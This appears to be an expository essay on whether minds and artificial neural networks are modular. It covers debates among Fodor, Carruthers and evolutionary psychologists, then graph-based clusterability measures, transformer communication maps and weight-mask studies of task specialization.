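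In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers put forward an argument about evolvability:

1. Evolution builds biological systems in small steps.
2. Complex systems built in this way must consist of components that are functionally autonomous and separately modifiable.
3. The mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the mind is probably massively modular.

The second premise rests on the idea that selection cannot improve one component if every change to it spoils the others. Simon used his parable of the watchmakers to make a similar point about assembly. However, Woodward and Cowie replied that organisms have many traits that evolution cannot modify separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. Constraints on brain growth also seem to stop one area from changing size independently of the others.

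The two arguments for massive modularity support different properties. Cosmides and Tooby's premise concerns specialization, while Carruthers's concerns parts that can change independently, which is a causal notion. Neither argument carries over easily to artificial networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, so a change in one part can come with compensating changes elsewhere, and there is less pressure for parts to be separately modifiable.

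Carruthers's argument from computational tractability looks more relevant, since it applies to anything that computes:

1. Mental processes are computations.
2. They must be feasible with the time and energy that a brain has.
3. Only a system that lacks access to at least some outside information can be feasible in this sense.
4. So the mind consists entirely of such systems, and is probably massively modular.

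Samuels objects to the third premise because a system can have access to information without using all of it. An internet search engine, for example, has access to a vast number of pages but doesn't reread them all for each query. The final step is also weak, because lacking access to some information is a very easy condition to satisfy. Carruthers calls this condition wide-scope encapsulation, and every unit in a feedforward network satisfies it, since no unit has access to the layers after it. A neural network also doesn't need modules to limit its computation, because a dense network with a given number of weights takes the same number of steps whether or not its parts are encapsulated.

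### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered the evolutionary psychologists in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), partly by asking how information reaches the right module. If a mind had one module for triangles and another for squares, something would have to send each shape to the correct module. That mechanism would have to accept both shapes, so it would be less specialized than either module. Adding a module to sort shapes only raises the same problem again, because that module also needs something to supply its input.

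Barrett answers with an analogy to enzymes. Many kinds of enzyme float in the same cell, and each binds only to molecules that fit its shape, so the cell needs no sorting device. Modules could likewise share a common pool of information, each responding only to items that match its template. In Barrett and Kurzban's simpler example, light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, and nothing has to direct the light to the eyes.

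Barrett's answer to the regress is a good one, and it also describes a transformer fairly well, with the residual stream as the common pool and attention heads that each respond only to certain directions in it. But it moves far from Fodor's idea of a module. Barrett's modules may have access to almost everything in the pool and still process only a little of it, whereas Fodor's modules lack that access.

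Fodor's other main objection is that reasoning is often inference to the best explanation, which neither encapsulated modules nor computational systems of any kind can perform. Pinker (2005) responds in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that Fodor's own notion of computation covers parallel and analogue systems as well as ordinary programs. Showing that one style of computation fails would therefore not establish Fodor's broader claim. Large language models have since made that claim hard to defend, because they are computational systems and they routinely combine facts from distant subjects to explain something. They are not a counterexample to his narrower claim about encapsulated modules, because attention can draw on any of the preceding text, so a language model is hardly a set of such modules.

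### How much a module can lose

Massive modularity became easier to believe partly because its defenders required less of a module. Carruthers dropped the requirements of speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation in Fodor's sense. He then dropped domain specificity, automatic operation and dedicated circuits, which left little more than the requirements that a module can break down separately and that its inner workings are hidden.

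Barrett and Kurzban went further and defined modules by their functional specialization. For them, a module is a mechanism that natural selection shaped to do a particular job and that accepts inputs of a certain form. Every module is then domain specific, because they let any formal property of an input define a domain. Even the logical rule *modus ponens*, which takes "if p then q" together with p and yields q, is domain specific by this standard, because it accepts only if-then statements. They conclude that it isn't useful to ask whether a given system is modular, since all the brain's systems can be seen as modular.

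Critics complain that this leaves the thesis with almost no content, because nearly everyone who thinks the mind has parts thinks the parts do different things. Every hidden unit in a trained network accepts a certain form of input and performs a certain operation on it, so if training can stand in for natural selection, every useful unit would be a module. Stokes and Bergeron argue that this weaker notion, which does not require strict encapsulation, is also less able to explain why damage can impair one ability and leave the rest intact.

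Barrett and Kurzban argue that their notion is not vacuous, because a theory of what a mechanism is for predicts which inputs will affect it. They cite an experiment by Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces even though they knew it was fudge. Barrett and Kurzban infer that the system that produces disgust does not take in this sort of knowledge. This claim is testable, but it is also a claim about encapsulation, limited to one system and one type of information. Their defence works for hypotheses about particular mechanisms but lends little support to the general thesis that the mind is modular throughout.

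### Modules that form and regions that do several jobs

Fodor expected modules to be largely innate. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that they can instead result from development. On this view, infants begin with biases towards certain kinds of input, and systems gradually become specialized and closed off as the child gains experience. This could account for skills that evolution cannot have prepared anyone for, such as driving or chess.

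The Müller-Lyer illusion fits this picture. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported in 1966 that Western adults were more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune. The variation seems to depend on experience during childhood. Yet adults who see the illusion still see it after learning that the lines are equal in length, so experience may shape a system that is encapsulated afterwards. Defenders of Fodor can accept this if they allow the environment some role in development. Only Karmiloff-Smith's version can apply to an artificial network that starts from random weights, because any modules must form during training.

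The neuroscientist and philosopher Michael Anderson challenged a different mark of modularity, dedicated circuits. His theory of neural reuse holds that the brain takes circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose and uses them for others. Most sizable cortical regions take part in tasks from several domains. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, once thought to be devoted to producing speech, also has a role in recognizing actions and imagining movements. Connectionist models, in which many units together represent each item, had already made this kind of overlap familiar.

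Reuse is a serious problem for structural modularity. Anderson does not think it refutes functional modularity, because two specialized systems could run on overlapping circuits, as two programs can run on one processor. The philosopher John Zerilli is more critical, and argues that the separable units found in the brain have little in common with the modules that Fodor or Carruthers describe.

### One region, several verdicts

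To see where the camps differ, suppose that a brain region responds to faces, cars and birds, that damage to it impairs only face recognition, and that expecting to see a friend changes its response to a stranger's face.

| What a module must have | Who requires it | Is the region a module? |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Fodor | No, because the expectation gets in |
| A specialized function | Barrett and Kurzban | Yes, if selection shaped it for faces and cars merely happen to meet its input conditions |
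| Separate breakdown and hidden inner workings | Carruthers | Yes, if its workings are also hidden |
| Dedicated circuits | Strict localizationists, whom Anderson opposes | No, because it takes part in other tasks |

Everyone in the table could agree on the facts about the region. Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that the whole debate over massive modularity is this sort of confusion, in which one side uses "modular" to mean functionally specialized and the other uses it to mean encapsulated. Egeland replied in 2024 that they had oversimplified both sides. Most supporters of massive modularity also require modules to be domain-specific, and some opponents attack the thesis on that point, so there is a real disagreement about how much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms.

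Egeland seems right that clearer definitions would not end the dispute, though they would make it easier to settle. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like evidence for a general-purpose mechanism. Supporters of massive modularity can answer that the modules share parts whose quality varies from person to person. Modules that share parts may still have different functions, but they can't be separate groups in one partition of the brain, and damage to a shared part could impair every module that uses it.

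## Structural modularity: clusters in the graph of weights

It is hard to show that a brain has dedicated circuits, the structural feature on Fodor's list, because neuroscientists know only part of its wiring. In an artificial network, researchers know every weight, so they can look for clusters without running the network. They usually turn the network into a graph and search for the division into clusters that gets the best score.

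### From weights to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a strength. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats every unit in a network as a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins each pair of units in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of 0.8 and −0.8 both give a strength of 0.8. Units in the same layer have no edge between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the nodes are channels (the maps that the filters produce), and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights connecting the two channels.

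This construction discards the direction of each connection and the sign of its weight. Signals travel through a feedforward network in one direction, but the graph's edges are undirected. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that most researchers accept this to keep the analysis simple. Losing the signs can hide structure. In the eight-weight network, six weights are 1 and two are −1, so all eight edges are equally strong and the graph has no clusters. Yet because of the signs, that network's two outputs separate cleanly along the sum and difference of its hidden units.

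### Two scores for a division

Suppose a network has four inputs and four hidden units. Inputs x₁ and x₂ each connect to both h₁ and h₂, inputs x₃ and x₄ each connect to both h₃ and h₄, and all eight of these weights are 1. A ninth weight, also 1, connects x₂ to h₃. The natural division puts x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂ in group A and the rest in group B.

The degree of a unit is the total strength of its edges. It is 3 for the two units at the bridge and 2 for the others. The volume of a group is the sum of its units' degrees, which is 9 for each group here. The normalized cut, or n-cut, takes the strength of the edges that leave each group, divides it by the group's volume, and adds up the results:

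n-cut = 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22

To explain this number, Filan and colleagues imagine cutting every edge in half, leaving a stub on each of its two units. They then pick a group at random and pick one of its stubs, with stronger edges more likely to be chosen. The chance that the stub came from an edge leaving the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, or 11% here. With *k* groups, the n-cut ranges from 0, when no edge crosses between groups, to *k*, when every edge does.

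Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan's score, *Q*, starts from the share of edge strength that lies inside the groups. That share alone is useless as a score, because putting the whole network in one group always raises it to 100%. *Q* therefore subtracts the share expected by chance. If someone cut all the edges into stubs and joined the stubs again at random, each unit would keep its degree, and a group with volume *v* would contain about (*v*/2*m*)² of the total strength *m*. So

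Q = Σ [ (strength inside the group)/m − (v/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups. In the example *m* is 9, each group contributes 4/9 − (9/18)² = 0.194, and *Q* is 0.39. Dividing the same network into its input layer and its hidden layer gives a *Q* of −0.5 and an n-cut of 2, the worst possible, because units in the same layer have no edges between them. A single layer can therefore never be a module by this criterion, even though engineers often describe networks as modular because they consist of layers.

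*Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) scores a whole graph by the highest *Q* that any division of it achieves, which is at least 0 and always below 1. Minimizing the n-cut requires choosing the number of groups first, and the search will return that many groups even if the graph has no real clusters. Maximizing *Q* lets the number vary, so a search can end with one group, meaning that the graph doesn't divide.

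### Spectral clustering

The eight-unit example has 127 possible divisions into two groups, and a computer can check them all. A network with a thousand units has far too many to check, and no known method finds the lowest n-cut efficiently in every case. Filan and colleagues therefore used an approximate method called spectral clustering.

The method assigns numbers to the units so that strongly connected units get similar numbers. Let *A* be the table of edge strengths and *D* the table with the units' degrees along its diagonal. The normalized Laplacian is

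L = D⁻¹(D − A)

*L* takes a list with one number per unit and subtracts from each unit's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. If the list is an eigenvector of *L*, this difference is the same multiple of every unit's own number, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue therefore means that every unit has nearly the same number as its neighbours.

The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every unit the same number, which says nothing about clusters. In the example the next eigenvalue is 0.14, with these numbers:

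| Unit | x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | x₂ | h₃ | x₃ | x₄ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.16 |

Group A gets positive numbers, group B gets negative ones, and the two units at the bridge get the numbers closest to zero. For *k* clusters, the method takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each unit *k* coordinates. The k-means algorithm then sorts these points into *k* groups by assigning each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating.

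The eigenvalues can also suggest how many clusters there are. In the example, the third eigenvalue is 0.81, and the wide gap between it and the second suggests two clusters. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) counts modules in trained networks this way. A network that processes four inputs separately should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. Filan and colleagues instead fixed the number of clusters at 12 for all their main results.

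### Clusters that arise by chance

A low n-cut or a high *Q* doesn't show that training organized the network, because search algorithms find clusters in random graphs too. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, worked out why. Take 200 nodes and link each pair with a probability of 2%. If someone divides the nodes into seven equal groups blindly, each group will contain about 8 links. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links in each group, which gives a *Q* of about 0.5. For a random graph with *S* nodes and *c* links per node on average, they approximate the best *Q* as

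Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S)(2/c)^(2/3)

*Community detection in graphs* (2009), a survey, concludes that a graph's modularity *Q* is significant only if it is appreciably higher than the maximum *Q* of random graphs with the same size and expected degrees. This maximum is higher when the graphs have fewer links.

This makes some claims of modularity weaker than they sound. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a design for language models, reports that a graph with positive modularity appears in the parameter matrices during training. In one of its experiments, keeping only the strong entries of such a matrix left a graph with 8,192 nodes and 46,820 edges. By the formula above, a random graph of that size would reach a *Q* of about 0.31, so a positive value alone is very weak evidence of modularity.

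To account for chance, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the result, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling changes where the weights are in each layer but not their values. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the reason must be how its weights are arranged, not just how many are zero or how unequal they are.

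This gives two notions of clusterability. A network's absolute clusterability is its n-cut, which can be compared with that of an untrained network. Its relative clusterability is how far its n-cut falls below the n-cuts of its shuffled copies.

### Clusters in trained image classifiers

Other researchers had grouped units into modules, but the earlier papers that Filan and colleagues review had not shown that trained networks are more modular than untrained ones or than networks with the same weights in each layer. To test this, the team first trained multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units each to classify either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They trained each network for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while pruning it, gradually setting weights to zero until 90% were zero.

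Some networks were also trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, or with a penalty on either the absolute values of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2). The table gives averages over five networks for the digits.

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
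| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Untrained networks of this shape had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Filan and colleagues found that the trained networks appeared more clusterable than these in absolute terms, except those trained with both an L1 penalty and pruning, whose average n-cut of 10.06 was only slightly lower. The unpruned L1 networks show why it matters whether clusterability is absolute or relative to shuffled copies, because they look more clustered than the plain networks but far less clustered than their own shuffled copies.

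Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain networks by 1.14, but it also lowered that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the change came from sparsity. Dropout had a clearer effect on the arrangement of the weights, tripling the n-cut gap between pruned networks and their shuffled copies from 0.30 to 0.90. This was unexpected. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, points out that dropout should discourage clusters, because training with randomly missing inputs favors spreading each unit's weights widely.

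The clusters are nevertheless weak. Dividing an n-cut of 8.35 by 12 gives the share of connection strength at a typical cluster's units that leads out of the cluster, which is about 70%, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. The 2020 version describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the same seems true of these. In Simon's building, by comparison, only about 2% of the coupling crossed between rooms.

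The result also depends on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, pruned networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies in nearly every case, but with 2 clusters none was. This is probably because the best cut into two separates the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling inside each layer doesn't change the total strength between layers, so this cut scores the same in every copy. Its low n-cut, about 0.33, probably reflects only the layered design, although it looks like strong clustering.

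Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clusters come from learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels failed to learn the labels. Their n-cuts stayed at the level of untrained networks until pruning, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the team cut the number of images to 3,000, networks trained without dropout memorized them all, and each of the ten networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to be a by-product of fitting the data, even data with no structure, rather than of gradient updates alone.

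If clusters reflect separate computations, a network trained on a task with two independent parts should have more of them. The "halves" datasets put two narrow digits side by side in one image. In one version, both digits are the same and the network must name the digit. In the other, they usually differ and the network must give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately before combining the results.

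For pruned networks, the n-cut was 0.11 below that of the shuffled copies when the digits matched and 0.72 below when they differed, as the hypothesis predicts. With pictures of clothes, this gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41, and the n-cut itself was slightly higher when the pictures differed. Contrary to the hypothesis, networks trained to classify digits in some images and count vertical lines in others had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either task alone. A network with one region for each task should have had a lower n-cut than both.

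The evidence from small convolutional networks was weaker. After pruning, none of the plain ones was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies, and on average they were less clusterable. A larger VGG network, trained on small colour photographs, was clusterable relative to its shuffled copies only with both pruning and dropout, when its n-cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the copies.

Six published networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, only 1.4% below its copies' average of 4.185. That difference is dozens of standard deviations because the copies hardly varied. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six at 2.91, but its copies averaged 2.94. Its designers gave it parallel branches, which shuffling preserves, so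 its clusters come almost entirely from its design rather than from training.

To add clusters on purpose, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit in some perceptrons one of ten tags before training, then weakened the weights between units with different tags and strengthened the rest. After training on digits and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and accuracy was essentially the same. The tags were unrelated to the digits. Networks can therefore perform the same task equally well with very different amounts of structural modularity, so the amount in any one network may reveal little about the task. Similar attempts with convolutional networks had much less effect.

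### Different weights, same network

The measurements above count a larger weight as a stronger connection, but the size of a ReLU unit's weights is partly arbitrary. As in the eight-weight network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the network's output.

Suppose someone does this with a factor of 10 to h₃, the hidden unit at the bridge in the eight-unit example, and measures only the weights between inputs and hidden units. The bridge now has a strength of 10, and so do the edges from x₃ and x₄ to h₃. Group A's volume is 18 and group B's is 54, so

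n-cut = 10/18 + 10/54 = 0.74

The n-cut has risen from 0.22 to 0.74, and *Q* has fallen from 0.39 to 0.10, although the network still computes the same function. The best division changes too. Moving x₂ into group B now gives an n-cut of 0.36, so a clustering algorithm would probably report different modules. Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't solve this, because the copies contain the altered weights.

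One remedy, described by Filan and colleagues, is to fix the scale of the weights before building the graph. For each hidden unit, they rescale the incoming weights and bias together so that their squares add up to 2, then adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. If the biases are zero, the example then has an n-cut of 0.19 whether or not someone has multiplied the weights by 10. They used this step when training networks with a penalty that encourages clusters, since rescaling alone could otherwise reduce the penalty. Their main measurements on perceptrons use the trained weights without this rescaling.

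Normalizing answers the simplest form of the objection, because all the rescaled versions of a network get the same graph. But the choice of scale is a convention. Fixing the size of the outgoing weights instead would also give all the versions a single graph, but that graph would differ from the first and have different scores. A defender can add that training doesn't usually produce extreme scales. An L2 penalty, for instance, is lowest when the squares of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums. That makes the problem less serious in practice for some networks, but the size of a weight still isn't the same as its influence.

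Biases cause a separate problem because the graph leaves them out. Suppose the inputs in the example lie between 0 and 1, and h₃ has a bias of −3. Its three incoming weights are all 1, so its weighted inputs add up to at most 3, and ReLU always sets it to zero. The bridge then carries no signal and the two groups are independent, but the n-cut is still 0.22. Filan and colleagues drop units that have lost all their weights to pruning, but a dead unit like h₃ keeps its weights and stays in the graph. Finding out how often a unit is active requires running the network, and clusters built from activations are a different kind of measurement.

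### The graph of a transformer

For transformers, even defining the graph is difficult, because two attention heads in different layers have no weight between them. Each head instead reads from the residual stream and writes to it. The simplest solution is to make each coordinate of the stream a node, but the graph would then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, since the stream has no preferred ones.

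A stream with two coordinates is enough to show this. If one component writes only to the first coordinate and a later one reads only from it, and a second pair does the same with the second coordinate, the graph has two groups with no edges between them and an n-cut of 0. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees and adjusting the components to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but every component now connects equally to both coordinates. The same two groups then have an n-cut of 1, which is what two groups of equal volume would get by chance.

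Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoids the problem by leaving the coordinates out and linking components directly. If *W* is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream and *R* the matrix through which a later component reads from it, the strength of the link is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This extends the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues, who used a similar score on individual pairs of heads. For components that read or write a single direction, *C* is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotating the stream doesn't change *C*, and neither does multiplying either matrix by a constant, so this measure avoids the simplest rescaling problem as well.

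Wang computed *C* for every possible pair of components in seven models. Two heads can be linked in three ways, because the earlier head's output can affect what the later head looks for, which tokens match, or what it copies from them. In untrained models, nearly all the links were about as strong as random directions would produce. In the trained models, 70–89% of head pairs were well above or below that level. Training therefore organizes the connections between heads, but a graph of all these pairs would be too dense to be useful, so Wang kept only the links that were exceptionally strong for their type and for the number of layers between the heads. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links in the smallest version of GPT-2.

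The resulting graph connects 133 of the model's 144 heads, with 717 linked pairs. Wang divided it with the Louvain algorithm, which merges groups step by step as long as *Q* rises. This produced five communities, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and a *Q* of 0.28. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

A *Q* of 0.28 gives little reason to think that GPT-2's heads are more clustered than they would be by chance. The formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives about 0.27 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links. The comparison is rough because it doesn't account for some pairs having more than one link and some heads having many more partners than others.

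Other evidence suggests that the communities are not just noise. The Louvain algorithm's result depends on a random starting order, and Wang ran it ten times. The other nine divisions agreed with the first at an average of 0.84, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which help it continue a repeated passage by finding what came next the first time. Holding the community's outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, while doing the same to random sets of heads with the same number in each layer typically removed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community found from the weights also contained other heads that mattered for copying.

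This supports only one of the five communities, since Wang did not test the others. The result is also harder to interpret in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, which is a large share to call a module for copying. The graph that Wang divided into communities also leaves out the units of the MLP layers, although the full map includes them.

The links also show only which heads could communicate, not which ones do on a given text. The same limit applies to the structural graph that Li, Han and colleagues built from similar products of weight matrices in *Transformer Connectomics* (2026). They don't divide by the size of the matrices, so heads with large weights get stronger links, and they leave out the MLP layers. They found clearly different patterns of links in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and heads, so the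 graph reflects how a model was trained as well as its design. But they looked for communities in the heads' activity, not in this graph, so their results don't show whether its links form clusters.

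## Functional modularity: specialization on tasks

Wang's map of GPT-2 doesn't show what any attention head does. Finding that out requires running the network and deciding what it means for a part to have a function.

### What a part is for

One way to describe a part's function is by what it responds to. The heart, for example, beats faster when there is adrenaline in the blood. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, so the heart's function is to pump blood if we want to explain circulation. On a third view, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. The sound of the heartbeat can be a function in Cummins's sense, because it helps doctors diagnose disease, but not in the third sense, because natural selection did not keep the heart for its sound.

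The same distinctions apply to a network that classifies photographs. Suppose one of its units responds to blue backgrounds and contributes to recognizing airplanes. Training kept the unit because it reduced the error on the training photographs. If the network is then given a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, the unit may contribute to a mistake, although training did not select it for that.

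Functional modularity is closest to Cummins's notion, and it depends on which capacities the researcher wants to explain. But many of the easiest measures only capture what a part responds to.

### Measures of specialization

A selectivity index divides the difference between a unit's average activations on two tasks by their sum. Task variance measures how much the unit's activation varies across inputs within a task. Suppose a unit's activations on four inputs are 0, 2, 4 and 6 in task A, and 5 every time in task B. Its averages are 3 and 5, so its selectivity index is (3 − 5)/(3 + 5) = −0.25, which makes it slightly selective for B. Its variances are 5 and 0, so by task variance it is entirely specialized for A. The unit carries information about the input only in task A, but its steady activation in task B may still matter, for instance by keeping another unit active.

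Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a property of the input from the activations of one part of the network. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, those activations contain information about that property.

Researchers can also find the set of parts that a network uses for each task and measure how much the sets overlap. Suppose addition uses 10 weights, multiplication uses 38, and 6 weights belong to both sets. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared weights by the number in either set, which gives 6/42, or 14%. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which gives 6/10, or 60%. The IoU is low partly because the sets differ in size. Overlap, like clusters, should be compared with a null model. If the network had only 100 weights, a random set of 10 would share about 38% of its members with the multiplication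 set.

### Learning a weight mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to find the weights that a network uses for a particular job. They studied weights rather than units because two jobs can pass through the same unit along different weights, in which case the unit is little more than a shared wire. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
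2. Choose a target job, usually a subset of the training data, such as only the additions.
3. Give every weight a number *l* that sets the chance of keeping it, 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Every chance starts at 90%.
4. Draw random masks of zeros and ones from these chances, multiply the weights by them, and measure the error on the target job. Adjust the *l* values to reduce this error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the *l* values. Repeat many times.
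5. Keep each weight whose final chance is above 50%, and set the rest to zero.

The penalty lowers each weight's probability of being kept, so a weight tends to remain only if the task requires it. The mask must be binary because other values could rescale the weights and create a function the network never learned. A binary choice has no useful gradient, so Csordás and colleagues compute the output with the binary mask but calculate the gradient as if the mask were smooth.

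If α is too small, the masks keep unnecessary weights and seem to overlap more than they should, while too large an α removes essential weights. The team therefore trained a mask on the full task first, raised α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered α slightly. The masks were stable in a check on an image classifier, where two masks trained for the same job had an average IoU of 93%.

Keeping only the weights in a mask tests whether they are enough to perform the task. Inverting the mask, which removes those weights and keeps all the others, tests whether the rest of the network can perform the task without them.

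### Different jobs, different weights

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to add or multiply pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten training runs.

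| Weights kept | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask is sufficient for its own operation but fails on the other. When the feedforward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add the numbers in multiplication problems. The LSTM tended to output a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

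The inverted masks show only limited separation between the two operations. The feedforward network could still multiply fairly well without its addition weights, but it could do neither operation well without its multiplication weights. The LSTM failed at both operations whichever set was removed. The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the overall IoU could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or 26%, even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights.

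Image classifiers also had specialized weights. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class each time. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by close to 100% for some missing classes. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the small network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on the missing class fell further in networks trained with dropout, which fits Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout made the weights more clustered.

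### The same job, different weights again

Sun and Guyon list reuse and specialization as separate properties that people expect of modules. An engineer who needed to add two pairs of numbers would probably build one adder and use it twice. To see whether networks do this, Csordás and colleagues trained them to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the other set to zero, so it could use the same hidden weights for both.

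| Weights kept | Feedforward: *a* + *b* | Feedforward: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The two additions shared almost no weights, and the network could still do either one after the weights for the other were removed. The two identical tasks were therefore easier to separate than addition and multiplication had been. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks shared weights mainly where tasks had the same inputs and outputs, not where the tasks were similar.

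A method that can't detect sharing would give the same result. To rule this out, the team copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the pairs were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

They propose that this happens because routing is hard to learn. To share one adder, the network would have to deliver both pairs to it in the same format and send each answer to the right outputs. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for this, so the same weights must both move the data and transform it.

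Spare capacity probably matters too. In another experiment, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a different shuffle for each task. The first layer could undo each shuffle, so the later layers could in principle have served every task. Yet less than 20% of the weights were shared until the network ran out of unused ones. When a network has room for a second adder, training puts little pressure on it to develop the routing that a shared one would need.

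Little overlap between two masks doesn't rule out reuse, because a mask finds only one small set of weights that is enough for a sum, and other weights could serve both sums. When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. They suspect that the network contains several subnetworks that can each perform the task, but they leave the cause open.

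### Sub-tasks inside a single task

Addition and multiplication were separate tasks from the start, but Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, asked whether networks also divide up a task that the training data presents as a whole. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three of the images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately or learn only the combination.

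Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each sub-task, using a different method that also yields zeros and ones. They then used two sets of problems. In the first, the odd image showed touching shapes with neither inside the other, so solving it depended on "inside". In the second, the odd image showed one shape inside another without touching it. A subnetwork specialized for "inside" should do better on the first set than on the second, and the network without that subnetwork should do better on the second. They call this pattern structural compositionality, although it concerns function rather than clusters in the wiring.

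The experiments used two image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a small language model, BERT-Small, whose task was to find the sentence with a grammatical mismatch, such as a singular subject with a plural verb. In all 16 combinations of network and sub-task, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own sub-task, but removing it produced a significant difference between the sub-tasks in only 8. Whether networks look modular therefore depends heavily on the test used. BERT-Small gave more consistent results when it had been pretrained on ordinary text, but pretraining made no clear difference for the image networks.

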